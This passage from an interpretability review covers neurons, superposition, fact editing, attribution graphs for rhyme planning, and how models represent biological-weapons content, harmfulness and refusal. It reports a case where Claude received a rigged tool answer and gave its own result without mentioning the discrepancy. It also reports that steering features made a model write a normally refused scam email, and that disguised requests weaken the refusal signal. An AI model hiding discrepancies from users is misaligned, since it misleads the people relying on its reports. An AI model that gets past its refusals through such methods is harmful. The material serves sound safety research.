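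An average rise in loss can also hide large effects on rare subjects. If weak activations mattered mainly for virology, removing them would hardly change the average over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to both Goodfire studies, testingthewaters notes that interpretability research set out partly to explain what models do in unexpected situations, which averages over ordinary text don't measure well.

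### One output for unrelated inputs

Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts.

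They used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

The choice of lens also affects the figure. A second contribution could go unnoticed if it has no single-token name. "John" can also refer to a person or be part of a tool's name, so someone looking for the apostle in this neuron would also find the password-cracking tool.

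The "John" neuron still usefully corrects the older evidence by showing that an odd mixture of inputs can have a simple explanation. Practical results also favor neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the directions neurons write steered models about as well as directions found by training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons to trace how models produced particular outputs, and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features did (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

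### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Each neuron could respond mostly to one concept even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to the same 4,096-dimensional stream, so their output directions must overlap to some extent.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition in both places would produce too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If neurons did many unrelated jobs, we would expect more parts than neurons.

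This division would help explain why both sides have good evidence. An SAE trained on the stream would find directions that match no single neuron, because many neurons contribute to the stream. But it wouldn't explain why the neurons that Templeton and colleagues inspected seemed to respond to unrelated things. They studied Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and judged its neurons by inputs alone, so repeating their comparison using outputs would be informative.

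Not all of Anthropic's researchers have adopted the newer view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic, but it focuses on how crowding in the stream also affects the weights. If the directions for "sonnet" and "tax" overlap slightly, the weights will connect them even if the two never occur in the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Someone who looked for poetry by following the largest weights could therefore follow connections that the model never uses.

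### Rings, regions and unreliable directions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction, even when the model represents them cleanly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are spaced evenly, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Moving two days forward is always a turn of about 103 degrees. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, and a model would need a special rule to get from one to the other.

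A feature counts as multi-dimensional only if it can't be broken down into simpler ones. Verse and rain together take up two dimensions, but they vary independently, so they are two separate features. The coordinates of a weekday belong to a single feature because each limits the possible values of the other. Engels and colleagues also changed the position on the ring while Mistral and Llama were answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the models' answers changed to match.

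A probe can still work when the days lie on a ring. The dot product with Wednesday's position is 1 for Wednesday and 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, so a threshold between those values picks out Wednesday. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore looked for more serious exceptions. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produced a different behavior, such as writing negatively, at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

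Neither result should be possible if a direction simply measured how much of a concept was present. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, though, and a model may never produce anything like them on its own. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are artificial too, and that trained vectors steer better. The experiments show that testing a direction at one strength isn't enough. The tennis feature in Ronge and colleagues' study, which changed a model's favorite sport to soccer at low strength, may be a milder case of the same problem. The experiments don't show that ordinary concept directions are unreliable, and Hewitt accepts that some may be truly linear.

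Poetry has no natural cycle like the days of the week, so a model is more likely to represent it as a region than a ring, with different poems in different parts of the region. A probe could then find a direction that works well on average but misses prose poems.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Activations only show a concept while the model is using it. To find where a model stores a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

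1. In the first run, the model answered "Seattle" and the researchers saved its activations.
2. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one saved activation vector, then measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The most effective single restoration, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

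They tested this by editing one layer's weights. An MLP's second matrix *W* turns a vector of neuron activations *k*, which identifies the subject, into an output *v*, which carries information about it. To replace the fact, they worked out an output *v*′ that would make the model give the new answer, then changed the matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* records which neuron activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and it helps keep other facts unchanged. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*′. For example, if *C* is the identity matrix and *k* is (1, 0), another subject with activations (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change.

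The edits worked well, even on reworded prompts, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing facts at different layers of GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. There was almost no such relation. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in how well edits replaced a fact, and adding the tracing results for that fact barely improved the prediction. Other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, showed a weak relation at best.

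Each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what another layer adds without removing it. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 adds 2 units of "Seattle", and someone edits layer 15 to add 5 units of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although layer 10 still adds "Seattle". A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but the original fact may still be stored elsewhere. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge.

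Tracing also has a coarse resolution. Ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons, 6,400 in each layer. Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons in newer models and usually had to change many before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

A model may store even a simple fact in more than one place. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The first starts from the tower and the second from the city, so the model retrieves them in different ways.

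### What "location" can mean for a broad concept

"Biological weapons" covers thousands of such facts, along with the ability to recognize the subject in a thriller or a treaty. The model may use one set of neurons to recognize anthrax and others to retrieve how the disease spreads. A direction in a middle layer could still reflect the activity of all these neurons, and so summarize the subject well even though the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

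A model can also represent the same concept separately for different uses. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the directions of the Jacobian lens, Claude named a French author but kept writing in Spanish. Claude represented the language it was reading in at least two places, and the swap changed only one of them.

What counts as finding a concept therefore depends on the purpose. A detector needs only one place where the concept is readable, even if the model doesn't use the information there. Steering needs a place that influences the output, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest there may be several. Deleting a capability is much harder, because the model could still produce the answer through any remaining route, including one it rarely uses on ordinary text.

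## Can located concepts explain what a model wrote, such as a rhyme?

To explain why a model wrote a particular word, researchers need to find the relevant concepts inside it and also learn how they led to that word. An attribution graph diagrams this path for one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its links show how strongly each feature raised or lowered others and, in the end, the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make these graphs. Its companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses them to investigate how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, writes a rhyme.

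### How an attribution graph is made

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which features take over the work of the original's MLP neurons. The features come from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer *l* is therefore a sum:

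*y*(*l*) = *W*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + *W*(2→*l*) *a*(2) + … + *W*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

Here *a*(1) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and *W*(1→*l*) converts them into a contribution to layer *l*. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

A replacement model is only a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by reusing the original model's rescaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on earlier ones. They also add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the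 match isn't evidence that both models reach the output by the same steps.

With the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum. Each link contributes the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the link. Suppose that three features feed into a "rabbit" feature:

| Earlier feature | Strength | Weight of link | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
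| Rhymes with "it" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Carrots | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Tax | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The total is 2.0. If that is above the feature's threshold, the "rabbit" feature is active at a strength of 2. If its link to the output word "rabbit" has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to that word's score, and 1.8 of that comes from carrots. Researchers trace influence backwards in this way, from one output word through the features that raised its score to the words of the prompt.

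Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps the nodes and links that most influence the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and what remains explains about 20% less of the behavior. This often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step, despite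 the direct link.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to write the line one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end. In that case, the model would have combined the features for the rhyme and the subject at the last word.

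The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These features then influenced the choice of the last word, several tokens later.

To test whether the model was using the candidate rhymes, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Claude then tended to end the line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed. A graph for the word "like" in the original line helps explain this. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". With "habit" as the target, the line no longer needed a comparison.

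They also tested whether it mattered where in the prompt they intervened. At one token at a time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The test used one poem, and the published description omits the steering strength, which makes the test harder for others to repeat.

In a broader test, researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Claude normally ended the next line with "night", but with the "green" features it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When the researchers added the "rabbit" features to a poem about rain, Claude ended its line with "hare", so the features may represent the animal as well as the word.

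"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme. The 70% figure measures how well an added word can control a line, but the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence that Claude was using a target word of its own. It is less clear how often Claude does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words Claude planned.

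### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the same couplet on the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit several times and included invented scraps of verse that weren't in the prompt.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". As in their experiment with the reward for even numbers, they rebuilt activations from both versions and steered Claude along the difference, this time at the line break. In one successful case, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

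The edit worked roughly half the time. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line. "Mouse" and "house" became about equally common, but together they ended fewer than 80% of the lines. Some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failures. The plan may act mainly in a different layer from the one the NLA reads. It may be spread over several tokens, so a change at the line break leaves part of the plan intact. Or the NLA may have rebuilt the activation imperfectly.

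Another of their experiments gives some support to the first reason. When they replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA trained on the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. Nobody had first found the best layer for Opus. But the two models may store their plans differently, so the comparison doesn't rule out the other reasons.

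Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rabbit-to-mouse edit also has a simpler possible explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made Claude more likely to say "mouse" in any context. The result fits the earlier evidence of planning but would be fairly weak evidence by itself.

### Planning and improvising in open models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for the same mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose weights are public. Given the carrot prompt, the model replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word between the two and removed the later word. No group of features met these conditions. "Habit" emerged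 only at the end, from features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to the planned word. An example of both is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen3 models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing that model's features for the coming word made "an" less likely.

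Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models planned much less when writing couplets. The larger ones showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. Attention then copies the rhyme sound to the current position, where it helps select a rhyming word.

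When researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-weight model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It normally rhymes about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written with and without the change, then had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line.

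Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They used difference-of-means directions to steer 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, from one rhyme sound to another. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering could also change words earlier in the line. Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward rhymes with "light".

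Their steering results don't justify that conclusion by themselves. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but even a model that improvises needs a rhyme sound, and that word is the obvious source. Changing the sound there would change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned it.

A second test is better evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the last word from each second line the models had written and hid the first line. In all 23 models, the remaining words predicted the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the lines must have contained some preparation for the rhyme.

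The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. To end a line with "sun and rain", the model needs to prepare for "rain" only a couple of words ahead. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B carried most of the steering effect in four couplets, and that these heads usually mattered toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that promoted "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Open models may often prepare a short closing phrase without shaping the whole line around a rhyme.

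Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) tested whether models use rhyme information at the line break. Probes could detect the coming rhyme there in the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. Those two models used the rhyme information at the last word of the first line, even though probes could also detect it at the line break.

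In Gemma 3 27B, the information moved from that last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui found five attention heads that moved most of it. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. The experiment changed the rhyme sound and didn't test whether Gemma had already chosen a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had with "rabbit".

Smaller models seem not to use the line break to choose a rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced the line-break activation at every layer in models with up to 2.6 billion weights. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a rhyme-word feature at the line break made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, because the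 models are far smaller and the method of finding features was different.

### How much of a poem this explains

Rhyme is unusually easy to study because it falls on a known word and a pronouncing dictionary can check it. Researchers can also change the target from "rabbit" to "green" and count how often the line changes to match. Metre involves every syllable in the line, so there is no single word to change. In these studies, the features closest to metre are the group in Qwen3 for the end of a line. They help explain when the model looks for a rhyme, but not how it arranges stressed and unstressed syllables.

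The graph for "like" shows that Claude wrote a simile partly because a comparison was a convenient way to reach "rabbit". But each graph explains only one output word, so a full account of the line would also need graphs for "hunger" and "starving". A sonnet would be harder to explain, because it has well over a hundred words and its rhymes can be several lines apart.

We learn even less about quality from the experiments. Adding "green" to a poem about a bot named Claude gave the line "who tried to be helpful and green", which counts as a success because it ends with the right word, whether or not the line is good. A model could also plan every rhyme and still write a dull poem, and much good poetry doesn't rhyme.

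### When a model explains itself

A model's explanation of its own output may not describe what happened inside it, although asking for one is easier than locating concepts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Claude did combine 6 and 9, as it said, but the graph showed no carrying of the 1.

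Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do arithmetic through weight changes that reduce its errors, so its explanations need not match the method it uses.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on texts that contain no addition problem. In one, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The mechanism they found in a simple sum therefore also helped explain how the model predicted a publication year.

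### From strange replies to faulty training data

A mistake in training is sometimes the most useful explanation of an output. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the word doesn't seem to have been the cause. NLA descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne.

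They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before Claude began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed to be treating the users as non-native English speakers on very slight evidence.

This suggested that in some training examples, a foreign-language message had been translated into English but the reply had not. A model trained on them would learn to guess a user's native language from small clues and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. They could check this explanation outside the model, which they can't do with a claim about a planned rhyme. Training a model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behavior.

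NLAs and attribution graphs can also support each other. In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed features for "ends with 91" already active on the original problem. When Claude gave its answer, it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's.

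### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, and experiments take additional time. This is fast for research, but explaining long answers this way would be slow.

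The largest known gap is in explaining attention. The method takes attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Qwen3 writes couplets, the central step is attending back to the first line, and Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to explain it. Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem when Claude produced the opposite of "small". Features for opposites seemed to work by changing where the model attended, which the graph couldn't show.

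*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. Explaining attention is still an open problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) said that researchers lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed another method.

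A graph can also show the wrong steps while predicting the right output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose mechanism was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with direct links, and the penalty for using many features favored the change. If this happened with a poem, a chain from "grab it" to a rhyme sound to "rabbit" could appear as a direct link from "grab it" to "rabbit". The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

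Interventions on the original model guard against some of these errors, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in what the model writes. But an explanation that passes this test for one output may not apply to the next. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, which improvised its rhyme, planned ahead in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma because it planned to sort a list by a particular column, and suppressing the feature for that column made it close the bracket instead. On other tasks it improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

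## What does a model represent about biological weapons?

How a model represents biological weapons is harder to study than how it represents rhyme, because researchers have no dictionary to check their findings against. The evidence comes mostly from labels on features and from prompts that people or language models have sorted into harmful and harmless, and both sources can be misleading.

### Ten features in Claude 3 Sonnet

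Templeton and colleagues published a list of safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, with short labels that Claude mostly wrote. Ten of the labels concern biological weapons or closely related subjects:

| Subject of the label | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons or warfare in general | 4 |
| Terrorists or states acquiring or using such weapons | 2 |
| Modifying viruses to make them more dangerous | 2 |
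| Accidental release or deliberate misuse of biological agents | 1 |
| Smallpox | 1 |

Nine of these features come from the largest dictionary and only one, for discussion of biological warfare, comes from the smallest. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, but the list is a selection, and either dictionary may contain more features related to biological weapons.

No single feature represents the whole concept. A news report about a laboratory leak might activate the feature for accidental release but not the ones for terrorism. Someone who monitored only one feature would therefore miss much of the subject, but monitoring all ten might also flag harmless text, such as a history of smallpox vaccination.

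The labels don't always make clear what a feature responds to. The two labels about modifying viruses mean almost the same thing, so they don't show how the features differ. Templeton and colleagues relate one feature to producing biological weapons in their main text, but the list labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons".

None of the ten labels is for instructions for making a biological weapon, although one is for descriptions of how to make drugs. This is weak evidence that Claude had no such feature, because SAEs often miss rare concepts and instructions might activate the discussion features too. In the published example of steering toward dangerous content, a feature for scam emails was set to ten times its highest natural value, and Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. Templeton and colleagues left open which features have to be active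 for Claude to give advice on producing biological weapons.

### One feature with two labels

Automatic labels for the same feature can differ widely. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features from public SAEs, lists two labels for a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini labeled it "keywords related to bio-weapons and biological research", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled it as technical terminology in formal documents, such as research papers and patents.

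The broader label fits the feature's frequency better. The feature is active on 0.462% of tokens in a sample of about three million, and biological weapons surely don't come up that often. The output tokens it promotes most, including "friendly" and "pulse", support neither label. Anyone who found this feature by searching for "bio-weapons" and used it to detect text about them would probably flag many patents.

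### Classifying prompts about biological weapons

If no single feature is enough, a classifier can combine many of them. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) tried this at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained logistic regression probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using either SAE features or raw activations, both from the middle layer. They used a small 18-layer model and then Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of about a million features. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

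They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. Because a prompt has many tokens, they also had to choose how to summarize each feature's strength across the prompt. Suppose a feature for dangerous pathogens has strengths of 0, 4, 0 and 1 on four tokens. Using only the last token gives 1, while max-pooling, which takes the highest value in the prompt, gives 4.

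With max-pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human-written prompts, using the last token worked better than max-pooling in the small model, and raw activations slightly outperformed features in Claude. The researchers didn't know why, but max-pooling gives the probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt, so the probe may have fitted quirks of the synthetic data. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved the results on every test set except the human-written one.

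Features outperformed raw activations most clearly on synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one (the area under the curve) was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations. In one example, when a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was written in misspelled shorthand, the raw-activation probe's classification changed, but the feature probe still classified the question as harmless.

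This result came from an SAE whose training data was 90% biology, so it may not apply to general-purpose SAEs like the ones Kantamneni and colleagues tested, which gave little benefit.

When a probe on the SAE's features did worse than one on raw activations, adding the SAE's reconstruction error closed the gap. A probe on the error alone did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that shrinkage, the SAE's tendency to underestimate the strength of its features, may leave a small remnant of each feature in the error.

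### A false cue in the training data

The study's most instructive result was the discovery of a flaw in its own data. Features come with example texts, so the researchers could see what the probe relied on. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting. It was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of the prompts that activated it were harmless.

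The correlation was real in those sets, but formatting does not affect whether a request is dangerous. To test how much formatting changed the scores, Bricken and colleagues made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version. Nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts scored as clearly harmless.

Both kinds of probe failed in this way. The raw-activation probe had learned the same cue, but this wasn't readable from its weights. When the researchers looked for weaknesses by inspecting raw activations instead, they found far less effective phrases. An SAE can therefore help check a detector's training data even if the detector reads raw activations.

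When the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained the probe, its scores fell on three of the five synthetic sets but did not change on the human-written prompts. The feature had apparently been helping only on synthetic data with the same flaw. If the researchers had tested only on those sets, they would have had a reason to keep it.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in probes for harmful requests of all kinds. Probes on seven models were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two other datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless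 versions of two of the datasets, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%.

Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing them, such as how to "kill" a Python program. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Their results show this for probes whose harmful and harmless training prompts come from different datasets, and so differ in style as well as content. But we can't learn from a badly trained probe whether the model itself represents harmfulness.

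### Topic, harmfulness and refusal

A question about the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shares a topic with a request for help making a weapon, but only the second is harmful. A model might refuse both or answer both. To understand why, researchers need to know whether it separately represents the topic, the harmfulness of the request, and the decision to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. They looked especially at requests that the model wrongly answered or refused. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused resembled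 other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second.

Steering provided better evidence. Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore also asked the models whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction doesn't merely promote words of refusal, since that would favor "No".

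The separation also helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain disguised requests weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so the model apparently still represented the requests as harmful when it answered them.

The two directions are more distinct in some layers than in others. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate in a middle layer of a multilingual model. It also found that the change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and almost perpendicular to the harm direction. The model could therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse less consistently in some of them.

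### Where refusal comes from

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how refusal develops inside a model. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of tokens typical of refusing with those of tokens typical of complying:

refusal score = log *R* − log *C*

Here *R* is the sum of exp(score) over the refusal tokens and *C* is the same sum over the compliance tokens. If *R* and *C* are equal before an MLP acts, the refusal score is 0. If *R* is 20 times *C* afterwards, the score is about 3, so the MLP has added about 3. If it adds 1 on harmless requests, about 2 of that 3 is specific to harmful requests.

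The researchers applied this measure to 18 pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The further training increased the MLPs' harm-specific contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs and concentrated it in later layers. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contributions before this training and 64% after it. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained models, and the further training didn't make them systematically more accurate.

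This suggests that a model learns about harm mainly from its original training text and later learns to refuse. But the evidence for early recognition comes from probes, which may have relied on phrasing, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. The evidence about refusal is stronger because it includes interventions. Changing attention outputs in earlier layers shifted the refusal score, and restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers removed much of that shift.

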